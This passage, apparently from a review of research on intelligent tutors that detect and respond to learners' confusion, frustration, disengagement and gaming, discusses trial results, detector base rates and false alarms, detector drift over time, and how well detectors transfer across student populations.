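The Kinect detector never triggered a message, so its group unintentionally received none. The log detector triggered one for nearly every cadet in the second and third scenarios, at about the same times as the scheduled messages, because the game tended to frustrate everyone at the same points. Learning did not differ significantly between the groups.

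Nearly all the cadets in the log-detector group got messages meant for frustrated people, but classroom observers never saw frustration in 38 per cent of the group. The observers watched each cadet only intermittently, so they probably missed some frustration, but the detector did little to distinguish frustrated cadets from the others.

DeFalco and colleagues suggest that this version of the game, which had three scenarios instead of five, may not have been frustrating enough for the messages to matter. They also accept that the earlier result may have failed to replicate. Either way, designers who know which parts of a game frustrate people can put encouragement there without a detector.

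### Redirecting attention

GazeTutor taught biology through conversation and used a commercial eye tracker to detect when a learner had stopped paying attention. It then displayed a message asking her to look at the tutor or at an important picture, and repeated what she had apparently missed. Each of the 48 learners studied four topics, some with these messages and repetitions and some without.

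The messages redirected people's gaze, though the effect weakened over time. Learners scored higher on deep-reasoning questions after using the responsive version, but they did not report more motivation or engagement. Learners with high scholastic aptitude gained substantially, those with average aptitude gained a little, and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse than without the responses.

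This is roughly the reverse of the AutoTutor result, where the learners who knew least gained most. The tutors responded to learners differently, so both results could be right. Repeating an explanation may help someone who could have understood it but wasn't listening, and do little for someone who found it too hard.

The main result is also hard to interpret because the responsive version presented some of the material twice, which could raise test scores even if the eye tracker triggered the repetition at the wrong moments. A comparison group that got the same amount of repetition at random moments would have shown whether the timing mattered.

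### Right answers in a doubtful voice

UNC-ITSPOKE is a spoken physics tutor with that control. It estimates from a student's voice and words whether she is certain of her answer. If she answers correctly but sounds unsure, she may have guessed. A tutor that only marks answers would move on, but UNC-ITSPOKE asks follow-up questions if the point is difficult, or explains the right answer more fully if it is easy.

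*Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) compared three groups. One got extra teaching when the tutor detected uncertainty, one got it after randomly selected answers, and one never got it. The first group learned slightly more than the other two, but the difference wasn't significant.

Detecting uncertainty could still be useful despite this result. With 72 people in three groups, the trial had a good chance of finding a difference only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more, a very large effect in education. The detector also missed much of the uncertainty, so learners got fewer adaptive responses than the designers intended.

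Students who got more of the responses learned more, which the researchers took as a sign that the approach has merit. But only correct answers could trigger a response, so students who answered more questions correctly had more chances to get one.

Researchers can check whether a tutor's detector or its response is at fault by having a person do the detecting. *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which a hidden human "wizard" interpreted each spoken answer and marked whether the student sounded uncertain. The software then responded in one of two ways. With the wizard's help, adapting to uncertainty could improve both learning efficiency and satisfaction, which suggests that detection was at least part of the problem in the automated version.

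The wizard data also show why designers shouldn't rely on what learners like. *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2009) reports that less expert learners learned most from one of the two adaptive versions but preferred the other.

Later versions also responded to disengagement. In Forbes-Riley and Litman's *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (2012), which again used a human wizard, motivation rose among the learners who got the most responses to disengagement. These learners had presumably disengaged most, so they had the most room to recover. Litman and Forbes-Riley's *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System that Detects and Adapts* (2014) automated the detection of both uncertainty and disengagement, and task success improved only among male users. This difference has no obvious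 connection to uncertainty, and a result found in only one subgroup needs to be replicated before anyone designs around it.

### Confusion that a tutor should leave alone

These systems are mostly designed to reduce negative states. Reducing confusion may be a mistake, however, and some researchers have deliberately confused learners.

In the experiments with contradictory characters, learners discussed scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor called Dr. Williams and a fellow student called Chris. The studies usually had a flaw, such as a missing control group. On some trials the characters agreed and were right. On others they disagreed, or both were wrong, and the learner had to decide which opinion had more scientific merit. The characters corrected every false statement before the end.

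The contradictions helped only the learners they confused. D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, found that they also helped these learners spot flaws in studies quite unlike the ones discussed. Learners were reluctant to admit to confusion, so the researchers also judged it from the learners' answers immediately after the characters disagreed. A tutor that relies on students to report their confusion would therefore miss some of it.

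In a related experiment, described in *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014), a computer tutor told some learners that their right answers were wrong. These learners took longer over their next response and spent more time reading an explanatory text. They learned more than people who got accurate feedback, but again only if they reported being confused. On this account, confusion helps by prompting people to stop, reread and reconsider.

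Whether learners resolve their confusion matters too. D'Mello and Graesser had people study how devices such as doorbells and toasters work, then diagnose a fault, like a doorbell that gives one short ding and goes silent. Afterwards the participants watched video of themselves and rated their confusion moment by moment. Some people's confusion rose, peaked and then fell as they partly worked out the fault. Others grew slowly more confused, never recovered and did worse on a later test. People who understand doorbells well would both resolve their confusion and pass the test, so this result alone doesn't show that resolving confusion causes learning.

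D’Mello and colleagues call confusion productive when it meets four conditions:

- It concerns the material being taught.
- The learner is paying attention to it and trying to resolve it.
- She is capable of resolving it.
- The software gives her support if she needs it.

Ana's confusion can be productive if it comes from substituting 3 into 5 − 2x and getting −1 instead of 11. But if she can't find the button to submit her answer, the tutor should just show her where it is.

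A tutor that explains everything at the first sign of confusion could hinder learning. D'Mello and Graesser cite a study of human physics tutoring in which students rarely learned a concept unless they had first reached an impasse, whatever explanation the tutor gave. The chatbot in the StudyChat course answered more than half of messages with complete solutions, which left students little chance to reach an impasse.

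D'Mello and Graesser propose a "zone of optimal confusion". The problem has to be large enough for the learner to notice but small enough for her to deal with, and her confusion has to last long enough for her to start working on it but not so long that she becomes frustrated. They had not measured any of these limits, which they expect to vary with the learner and the task. They also warn that most of the evidence comes from laboratories, and it is unclear whether the same patterns hold in classrooms.

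For now, a designer could ignore short episodes and respond to long ones. DeFalco and colleagues cite research in which brief frustration did no harm, while frustration that lasted a minute or more was associated with worse learning. A detector that reports only whether Ana was confused in the last 20 seconds doesn't help much with this unless the tutor also tracks how long her confusion has lasted and whether her attempts are improving.

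### Responding to gaming, and alerting the teacher

Gaming the system seems an easier case, since few people would argue for allowing it. Ryan Baker and colleagues built Scooter the Tutor, an animated puppy that looked unhappy when a detector found a student gaming. Scooter also gave extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. In their 2006 classroom study, students with Scooter gamed less, and those who got many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually did.

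The exercises probably helped students learn more than the unhappy puppy did, because they made students practise what they had avoided. But students got both together, so the study couldn't separate their effects. Also, no one assigned students to get many exercises. They got them by gaming in ways the detector could recognise.

Messages alone have had mixed results. DeFalco and colleagues describe two studies by Arroyo and colleagues. In the first, when a detector found that students were gaming the tutor, for example by clicking through hints, they received messages encouraging them to reflect on how they were learning, and both engagement and learning improved. In the second, messages about effort, strategy and the causes of success reduced gaming and frustration and increased interest, but had no effect on learning.

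Software can also leave the decision to a teacher. Lumilo, an application for smart glasses, displays symbols above students' heads as the teacher looks around the room. The symbols show, for example, who is making no progress despite many attempts and who may be gaming the system. Lumilo uses logs from mathematics tutoring software, so it doesn't need a camera pointed at the students' faces.

In 2018, Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven reported a trial with 286 middle-school students in 18 classes taught by 8 teachers. In some classes the teacher wore glasses with the full alerts, in others the teacher wore glasses that helped with monitoring the class but lacked the more advanced analysis, and in the rest the teacher wore no glasses. Students learned more with the full alerts than in either of the other conditions, and the gap between students with different levels of prior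 knowledge narrowed.

This is stronger evidence than most of the affect trials provide, because the middle condition accounts for the possibility that a teacher with new glasses may walk around more and pay closer attention. The teacher can also check an alert before acting on it by glancing at the student's screen or asking her a question, a safeguard UNC-ITSPOKE lacked. The alerts concerned students' progress and behaviour much more than their feelings, so the trial provides little evidence about the value of detecting boredom or frustration.

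### Five months of adaptive practice

The best recent evidence is also about knowledge. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested adaptive practice in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and chatbot, which had instructions to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each new problem for the other half.

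Standard knowledge tracing would have failed here because it counts first attempts as right or wrong, and beginners in programming rarely get a program right the first time, often because of a missing bracket. It would have detected no learning at all. The researchers instead used a language model to analyze each student's attempts and chatbot conversations. The model estimated how many attempts were serious, ignoring changes such as extra spaces, and whether the student was asking for explanations or just for answers.

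The software used this evidence in a cycle:

1. It kept a large set of guesses about the student, each combining a starting level, a learning speed and a ceiling on how well she could do.
2. After each problem, it gave more weight to the guesses that fitted her serious attempts and the quality of her conversation.
3. It simulated many possible sequences of future problems, at four levels of difficulty, and found the one that should leave her performing best.
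4. It set the first problem in that sequence, then started again with the new evidence.

At the end, students took a written exam in person without any devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adaptive practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. The gain was 0.215 among beginners and almost exactly zero among students who already had some skill in Python. Chung and colleagues say that, by some estimates, 0.15 is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling. That conversion assumes students improve by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year, which is a questionable assumption for a first programming course.

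Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time, made more attempts, and had more productive conversations with the chatbot. In a statistical analysis, the extra time and attempts accounted for nearly all of the gain, although Chung and colleagues caution that other differences between students could explain part of this link.

If the analysis is right, the software made students more engaged by giving them problems at a suitable level, without detecting boredom or sending encouraging messages. That fits the idea that boredom often comes from work that is too easy or too hard, and it suggests that a tutor can sometimes improve how students feel by estimating what they know. Knowledge and engagement aren't entirely separate here, though, because a student who keeps asking for answers may be disengaged as well as lost.

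The trial did not test whether matching problems to each student helped more than simply giving harder problems. Students with adaptive practice got harder problems on average than the others, and that difficulty may have helped anyone. Chung and colleagues argue against this using their pilot study, in which harder problems seemed to help only students with experience, but that analysis had just 28 students. A better test would add a third group in which each student got the sequence the software had chosen for someone else. That group would get the same mix of difficulty, but not matched to the student. According to Chung and colleagues, most earlier experiments on adaptive sequencing had more serious flaws, because they changed several things at once or used weak comparisons.

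### When "adaptive" means adapting to the subject

A tutor can also adapt without estimating anything about the learner. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, built for a Dutch tutoring company, that chooses among 20 sets of standing instructions for a language model. One set makes the model a warm coach who praises each step, and another has the student teach the topic to the model. The router chooses by subject and topic before the conversation starts, so a confused student and a confident one who open the same geography lesson have the same chance of getting each set.

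In March and April 2026, the researchers randomly assigned students to the router or to the company's usual instructions and analysed 656 conversations with 359 students in 13 subjects. Among conversations that reached at least five turns, those with the router were about three turns shorter (p = 0.007). Across all conversations, the difference in length was not significant (p = 0.63).

The shorter conversations are hard to interpret because a student may stop early after understanding quickly or after giving up. Also, if the router caused some students to finish in four turns, the comparison that found an effect excluded those conversations. Automated ratings of teaching quality were almost identical, at 0.565 with the router and 0.569 without it.

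The trial also found no clear effect on what students did next. When the router used the instructions it rated best, 19.1 per cent of conversations led to practice exercises, against 19.6 per cent with the usual instructions. When it chose more randomly, the figure was 28.1 per cent, but this increase wasn't significant either. The researchers also used exercise scores from a smaller sample to compare each student's better-rated conversations with their worse-rated ones, and found no significant difference. That comparison wouldn't have shown whether students learned more with the router than with the usual instructions.

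### Can the results be pooled?

The affect trials were so small and short that they could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in Taipei. A simple two-group trial needs about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. AutoTutor's trial had 84 people in total and lasted an hour. In the final combat-medic experiment, the cadets spent 15 to 20 minutes in the game. The evidence for adapting to knowledge is better, but none of these studies tested adapting to affect as rigorously.

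A meta-analysis can sometimes make up for small samples by combining the results of many trials, but the ones these researchers cite don't isolate the effect of adaptation. D'Mello and colleagues mention meta-analyses in which intelligent tutoring systems did well against other forms of teaching. But a complete tutor also provides practice, feedback and hints, so its overall success doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 51 studies that found a positive average effect on learning from using ChatGPT, whether or not it adapted to students. The effect varied widely between studies. Most of those with learning results lasted eight weeks or less, and the typical group had about 36 students.

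Adak and colleagues did not calculate an average for language-model tutors because the studies differed too much in their learners, length, comparisons and tests. Of the 88 studies they reviewed, only one measured delayed retention or transfer to new material. They also describe a tutor, Ruffle&Riley, that increased engagement but did not significantly improve short-term learning compared with reading, so measuring engagement can't replace testing what people learned.

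D'Mello and colleagues reviewed the affect trials without pooling them either. The one consistent finding was that the benefit almost always depended on the learner or the task. Averaging the results for AutoTutor and GazeTutor might show a modest gain, but it would hide that AutoTutor helped the learners who knew least while GazeTutor set back those with low aptitude.

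## How often are the estimates wrong, and what does a mistake cost?

Suppose an observer watches 1,000 twenty-second clips of students solving equations and labels the student as confused in 50 of them, or 5 per cent. A detector flags 60 per cent of those 50 clips, which gives 30 correct alerts. It also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 950, which gives 190 false alerts. Only 30 of the 220 alerts, or about 14 per cent, are correct, so if an alert leads the tutor to interrupt Ana, she probably isn't confused.

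| Detector | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, clears 80% | 30 | 190 | 14% | 79% | 0.15 |
| Catches 60%, clears 95% | 30 | about 48 | 39% | 93% | 0.44 |
| Never reports confusion | 0 | 0 | no alerts | 95% | 0 |

Clearing 95 per cent of the other clips makes alerts far more trustworthy, but it requires a better detector, because just raising the alert threshold would also miss more confused students. Even the detector in the first row has an AUC of about 0.7, which is higher than the AUC for detecting confusion by webcam in the physics classroom.

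The useless detector has the highest accuracy of the three, and the same can happen with real data. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Ordinal Engagement Measurement* (2025) reports that only 4.93 per cent of the test clips in DAiSEE, the public webcam collection, show low engagement. That is almost the same base rate as in this example.

An alert for confusion is also less likely to be right when confusion is rarer. In *Temporal Generalizability of Face-Based Affect Detection in Noisy Classroom Environments*, Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues report that observers in the physics classroom recorded confusion in 3.9 per cent of observations on the first day and 1.2 per cent on the second. With the error rates in the first row of the table, 11 per cent of alerts would have been right on the first day and 3.5 per cent on the second.

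### Accuracy above 90 per cent

Even a detector with the high accuracy that several recent papers report can raise more false alerts than correct ones. *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom* (Jie and Li, 2026) reports 93.3 per cent accuracy for a system that estimates emotions from images, audio and text and notifies instructors. If a detector were right that often about both confused students and the rest, it would raise about 47 correct alerts and 64 false ones in the 1,000 clips.

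Many high figures also come from conditions easier than a classroom, such as balanced test data. If 500 of the 1,000 clips showed confusion, 75 per cent of the alerts from the first detector in the table would be right, instead of 14 per cent, although the detector would be no better at telling confused students from the others.

Posed expressions also make the task easier. *A comprehensive deep learning framework for real time emotion detection* (Aly and Alotaibi, 2025) reports accuracies between 95.57 and 98.35 per cent on four collections of faces. The highest is for KDEF, a set of photographs of people posing basic emotions such as anger and happiness, with equal numbers of each emotion and no examples of confusion or boredom. The system also scored 98.09 per cent on the researchers' own data, but to interpret that figure a school would need to know how common each emotion was and whether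 the same students appeared in the training data.

Bosch and colleagues cite tests in which a face-reading program detected muscle movements with 90.1 per cent accuracy in posed expressions and 79.9 per cent in spontaneous ones. Those tests measured only how well the program detected movements, not how well it could infer feelings from them. *ClassMood*, an expression-recognition tool for teachers, was trained on two public datasets and was right 67.53 per cent of the time when tested on students' faces in real classrooms.

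In *Emotionally-Aware Intelligent Tutoring Through Affective Computing and Reinforcement Learning*, Sudharsan, Yogesh and Priyadharshinin (2026) report 90.1 per cent accuracy for a system that combines webcam images with students' response times, errors and requests for help. The abstract lists engagement, frustration, confusion and boredom as the detected states, but the face model classifies students as focused, sad, happy or stressed. The description of the model omits the base rates and does not indicate that the test students were absent from the training data.

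In a randomised trial with 250 undergraduates, students whose tutor used the emotion estimates improved by 42.1 per cent, against 29.7 per cent for those whose tutor ignored them. The first group also spent 35 per cent more time working. No group received the emotion-aware tutor's encouragement and changes of difficulty at random times, so the trial can't confirm that the estimates were accurate.

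### The same students in training and test

A detector can score much higher when it is tested on people whose data it was trained on. In an example constructed by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) in *Model validation in machine learning*, accuracy is 97 per cent when the same people supply both training and test data, and 71 per cent on new people. They point out that 600 EEG recordings from 30 people amount to only 30 independent cases if the goal is to predict how the detector will work on someone new.

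In *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning*, Hussein and Ouf (2026) distinguished confused learners from the rest with 78.5 per cent accuracy, using recordings of nine learners watching two-minute educational videos. But they cut each recording into windows of a fifth of a second or less, so one viewing could supply 600 windows, and the model could be trained on one window and tested on the nearly identical one next to it. They are unusually frank about this and call their result optimistic. They give no accuracy figure for new learners, but have released code so that others can measure it.

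The review *Data-Driven Insights into E-Learning* describes an attention detector with 99.75 per cent accuracy, and attributes much of that accuracy to the detector's 4,000 records coming from just 30 similar students. Training and testing on the same people is common in EEG research on emotion. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) found it in 35.7 per cent of the experiments it reviewed.

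Testing a model on new people isn't always enough. In many EEG datasets, researchers label each recording with the emotion that the video was meant to produce, so a model can get the label right by recognising the video. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested published models on both new people and new videos. The models' accuracy fell by between 2 and 44 percentage points. A tutor's detector could similarly learn which exercises usually confuse students, and would stop being useful when the school changed the exercises.

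Developers can also choose the wrong model by comparing accuracy, even on a fair test. *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* compared 11 models on DAiSEE clips of people who weren't in the training data. The model with the highest average accuracy across four states detected 10.9 per cent of the clips labelled as showing any confusion. The developer had already chosen that model for its accuracy and used it in a classroom session with ten students. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, detected 62.2 per cent of the confused clips but wrongly flagged 61.9 per cent of the others.

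### How much people disagree about the labels

These calculations treat the labels as correct, although people often disagree about them. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues had two people label the same log clips for gaming the system. The two agreed with a kappa of 0.62, almost the same as the 0.63 for the pairs who coded affect in Aplusix. The figure comes from only 60 clips, which probably included about three cases of gaming.

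Two coders with a kappa of 0.62 can still disagree often about a rare state. If each marked 50 of 1,000 clips as gaming, they would both mark only about 32 of the same clips. Judged against the second coder's labels, a detector that copied the first coder perfectly would miss about 18 cases and raise about 18 false alarms. In Levin and colleagues' study, one coder labelled all the clips used to build the new detectors, so the detectors learned to reproduce that person's judgement.

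People who watch short videos of strangers have less information to judge from. *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* describes agreement on the DAiSEE labels as moderate, particularly for frustration, and *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) argues that inconsistent labels make models trained on such data less reliable on new material. Observers agree even less with the learners themselves. For this reason, Hussein and Ouf's data has separate labels for whether the designers considered a video hard and whether the learner said it was confusing. A learner who already knows the topic might find a "hard" video perfectly clear.

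Some alerts counted as false may therefore be right. Suppose the observer in the opening example overlooked another 50 confused clips, and the detector caught 60 per cent of those too. Then 60 of its 220 alerts would be right, or 27 per cent instead of 14, but nearly three quarters would still be wrong.

Even a label that coders agree on can mean different things in different settings. Gaming is usually associated with less learning, but when Thomas, Asher and colleagues (2023) applied an established gaming detector to new experiments with an algebra tutor, the behaviour it flagged was not. A tutor that used the detector there might have interrupted students whose guessing wasn't harming their learning.

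### Detectors that age

Body signals can change from one day to the next. A student's average skin conductance may be higher on Tuesday than on Monday for reasons unrelated to her lesson, so a threshold set on Monday's data may no longer separate calm from arousal. Bosch and colleagues cite several studies in which physiological detectors did worse on a later day.

Face detectors seem to be more stable, at least over a few days. When Bosch and colleagues trained them on data from one day of the physics game and tested them on different students from another day, the average AUC was 0.658, compared with 0.667 when both sets of data came from the same day. The confusion detector's AUC fell the most, from 0.665 to 0.639. The sessions were only three days apart, in the same room with the same webcams, so the study can't show how well the detectors would work over a school year.

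Levin and colleagues tested a much longer gap. They trained gaming detectors on 2005 logs from Cognitive Tutor and tested them on 2021 logs from the same tutor, now called MATHia. The table shows AUCs for four kinds of model.

| Model | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
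| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate on data from its own period but no better than guessing 16 years later. XGBoost, a newer way of combining trees, did worse than guessing on the later data, tending to give higher gaming scores to students who weren't gaming. The single decision tree's accuracy hardly changed. The 2021 sample had only 31 clips of gaming, so the exact figures are uncertain, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

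The software had changed a lot in the meantime. Its designers had added delays between hints and expanded its list of common mistakes, so an error once logged as unusual might now count as a familiar misconception. Levin and colleagues suspect that such changes explain much of the decline, though they couldn't separate their effects from those of changes in the students.

Models that estimate what students know also become less accurate over time. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) trained models on one school year and tested them on later ones, using data from 2019 to 2024. Over the full period, Bayesian knowledge tracing lost about 0.03 in AUC and performance factors analysis lost about 0.05. An attention-based network that learned about each exercise separately lost about 0.17. It had 12.4 million parameters, compared with about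 2,000 for the Bayesian model, so it had far more opportunity to learn patterns specific to one year. The period included the pandemic, so accuracy might fall less over an ordinary five years.

A company can retrain a knowledge model cheaply because every answer is already labeled right or wrong. Detectors of confusion and gaming, whose estimates were the least reliable to begin with, cost more to keep up to date because the company has to pay people to label new data.

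### Which mistakes matter most?

Whether a tutor should act on a doubtful estimate depends on what the mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an alert is right, b the benefit of helping a student who needs it, and c the cost of giving the same help to one who doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p × b > (1 − p) × c.

With the first detector, 30 students would benefit for every 190 interrupted needlessly, so the benefit to each student helped (b) has to be more than 6.3 times the harm of each needless interruption (c). With the second, b only has to be more than about 1.6 times c. No one has measured b and c well for any of these responses, but the kinds of mistake clearly differ.

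| Mistake | Likely cost | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor misses Ana's confusion | She stays stuck for longer | The next check, her wrong answers, or her own request for help |
| It gives her a needless hint | An interruption, and a lost chance to work the problem out | She closes the hint |
| It wrongly moves her to easier work | Repetition, boredom and less progress | Harder problems, if the tutor still sets them |
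| It wrongly reports her to her teacher | The teacher's time, and perhaps a lower opinion of her | A conversation, or a look at her work |

Failing to detect confusion often does limited harm, because many students resolve brief confusion unaided and a detector that checks every 20 seconds can detect lasting confusion on a later check. If it misses 40 per cent of confused clips and its errors are independent, it will miss three in a row only about 6 per cent of the time. A missed case is more serious when a student has quietly given up, because she produces no wrong answers and doesn't ask for help.

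A needless hint can do more than distract a student for a moment. In Cognitive Tutor around 2005, asking for a hint on the first attempt at a step counted as a wrong answer. With the numbers for Ana's factorising, that would roughly halve her estimate, from 0.30 to 0.146. By 2021 only the final hint, which gives the answer, counted against a student, but a right answer after a middle-level hint still earned no credit. If a tutor applied that rule to hints it offered unasked, a false alarm could leave a student with an extra problem to solve.

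A wrong report to a teacher does little harm if the teacher checks it, but checking takes time. If the first detector assessed each of 25 students every 20 seconds, it would send the teacher about 660 alerts in a 40-minute lesson, of which 90 would be correct. No teacher could look into 16 alerts a minute. She would have to ignore most of them, including most of the correct ones, or trust them without checking.

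### Does a cheap mistake stay cheap?

The usual defence of weak detectors is that a tutor can restrict itself to fail-soft interventions, which do little harm when the learner didn't need them. If Ana isn't confused, she can ignore a small "Need a hint?" button beside her equation, while a student who is stuck can use it. By the inequality above, when c is close to zero, even an alert with a 14 per cent chance of being right is worth acting on.

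This works for a single alert, but a tutor makes many. A 40-minute lesson contains 120 checks. If Ana is confused for 5 per cent of them, the first detector will raise about 4 correct alerts and 23 false ones, or a needless offer of help roughly every two minutes. She may learn to dismiss all the offers without reading them, including the helpful ones. Repeated checks make the detector less likely to miss lasting confusion but more likely to interrupt a student who is fine. Over three checks, a student who is never confused has a 49 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

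A designer could make the tutor wait for two alerts in a row before responding. If errors were independent and each episode of confusion lasted through both checks, the detector would catch 36 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 4 per cent of the rest, and the share of alerts that were correct would rise from 14 to 32 per cent. The real gain would be smaller because errors tend to repeat. A student who always frowns when she concentrates will probably be frowning at the next check. A false-alarm rate of 20 per cent might therefore mean occasional interruptions for everyone or constant interruptions for a fifth of the class. The students most affected may also share a background. *Population validity for educational data mining models* (Ocumpaugh, Baker et al., 2014) found that affect detectors carried over less well to rural students than between urban and suburban ones.

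Mild responses offer the least protection against wrong estimates when the tutor stores those estimates. Sudharsan and colleagues' system records how prone each student is to anxiety and how well she tolerates frustration, and it learned to respond to frustration with easier problems and encouragement. Giving a student one easier problem is a mild response, but if the system wrongly records that she can't cope with frustration, it could keep giving her easier work for months.

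More data won't necessarily correct a student's profile. Suppose a detector catches 60 per cent of real frustration and wrongly flags 20 per cent of other moments for most students, but 30 per cent for Ana because it misreads her frown. If Ana is never frustrated, her profile will still show frustration 30 per cent of the time. A classmate who is frustrated a tenth of the time will show 24 per cent (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2). Ana will therefore rank as more frustrated than her classmate, and a longer record will make that wrong ranking look more reliable.

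Easier work can also hide the mistake. If Ana gets every easy equation right, her results may seem to confirm that the level was right, because she never gets to show that she can solve harder ones. A designer can prevent this by making estimates of feeling expire at the end of the lesson and having the tutor set a harder problem now and then, whatever the profile contains. If Ana solves it, her answer is direct evidence of what she can do and should count for more than an old guess about how she felt.

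## Which students do the estimates fail?

Developers usually test a detector on new students from the schools where they built it. This doesn't show whether the detector works for other groups of students, which is called population validity. A detector can score well on average and still fail for a particular group.

### Rural, suburban and urban schools

In 2014, Ocumpaugh and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on one population of students work on another, using data from ASSISTments users in rural, suburban and urban schools. They trained the detectors on observers' BROMP labels to recognize boredom, confusion, engaged concentration and frustration from 69 features of the interaction log. They then tested each detector on new students from its training population and on students from the other populations.

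| Training data | Test students | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One population | Same population | 0.26 |
| One population | Another population | 0.03 |
| All three populations | Urban | 0.18 |
| All three populations | Suburban | 0.16 |
| All three populations | Rural | 0.06 |

The detectors' A′, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.67 when they were tested on the population they were trained on to 0.52 when they were tested on a different one. Training on pooled data made the detectors usable for urban and suburban students but hardly helped rural ones. If a company published only the overall figure, rural schools could buy its product without knowing that its alerts were little better than chance for their students.

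Part of the problem may be the cutoff. *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-enabled Classrooms* (Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues, 2016) reports an average AUC of 0.65 for the pooled detectors, close to the 0.67 within a single population, but their average kappa was only about half the single-population figure. This suggests that moving the cutoff would recover some of the loss, as it did for Harrison and colleagues' detector of confidence. However, the AUC for rural students might be much lower than the 0.65 average.

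### Detectors that did transfer

Later results were more encouraging. *Time to Scale* (Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello, 2019) studied 69,174 students on Algebra Nation, an online mathematics platform, who submitted 133,966 reports of 18 mental states over a school year. According to D'Mello and Jensen, the detectors estimated these states from 22 general features, such as pausing a video or taking a quiz, in the five minutes before each report.

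Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019), in *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, grouped students by their typical use of the platform and by demographic features. A model trained on one group did about as well on the others. Models built for individual groups were only slightly better than a single model for all students.

Hutt and colleagues' detectors "transferred well" in the sense that they were about equally weak for every group. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.25 with students' reports, from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. If two students reported different levels of a state, a detector with a correlation of 0.25 would put them in the right order about 58 per cent of the time, assuming bell-shaped scores.

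Bosch and colleagues ran a similar test on webcam detectors, using the 137 students who played the physics game. Students reported their own gender, but two researchers judged ethnicity from the videos. They coded 57 per cent of the students as white and had to combine the rest into one group, because no other group was large enough to analyse. Detectors trained on one gender and tested on the other had an average AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.724 when trained and tested on the same gender. Detectors trained on one perceived ethnic group and tested on the other averaged 0.722.

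Results for individual states varied more. Detectors of engagement and frustration lost accuracy when tested on students of a different perceived ethnicity from those they were trained on. But a confusion detector trained on white students had an AUC of 0.673 on other white students and 0.766 on all other students combined. Bosch and colleagues attribute such gains to differences in base rates. However, the detector was trained on white students' data in both tests, and AUC does not depend directly on how common a state is. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, since observers saw confusion in only 1.5 per cent of their observations of the combined group, or roughly a dozen cases.

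The test also covers only moments when the software detected a face. If the software failed to detect some groups' faces more often, the AUCs would not reflect that.

### Why did the results differ?

| | ASSISTments | Algebra Nation | Physics game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Observers | Students' own reports | Observers |
| Evidence | 69 log features | 22 general log features | Face and movement |
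| Groups | Kinds of school | Clusters by use and demographics | Gender and perceived ethnicity in one school |
| Accuracy in a new group | Near chance | Almost unchanged | Similar on average, uneven by state |

A simple shortage of training data probably doesn't explain why the ASSISTments detectors failed to transfer to other populations. With the same amount of data, they worked for new students in their own population, and a shortage should have hurt performance on both tests. The video detectors transferred after training on only a few hundred observations at a time. Still, models trained on fewer than 1,500 cases were unstable in Jensen and colleagues' simulations, so a failure to transfer could be due to chance.

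The source of the labels might matter too. An observer might mistake a reserved student for a bored one, and a detector trained on such labels would fail in a school where quiet students were less common. Self-reports avoid the observer's assumptions, but students in different communities may mean different things by "bored". The physics study also relied on observers, so using their labels doesn't by itself prevent a detector from transferring.

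The best explanation seems to be how researchers defined the groups. The students in the physics study attended the same school and played the same game in the same computer room. Rural and urban students attended different schools, where teachers may have had different rules about talking or asking for help, and a detector could have learned those local habits. *Illuminating the Unseen* (Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a model that predicted teenagers' engagement from sensor data. The model was robust across the students' identities, but its performance differed significantly with surroundings such as room temperature.

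Researchers could test this explanation by using detectors trained at one rural school at another. If the detectors fail there too, the differences between individual schools matter more than whether a school is rural or urban.

### Four routes to unfairness

Training data may leave a group out. Fragkiadakis and colleagues could not examine race in their attention estimator because a face-analysis program classified about 95 per cent of their 57 students as white, leaving about three others. The program could have misclassified some students, so these counts may be wrong.

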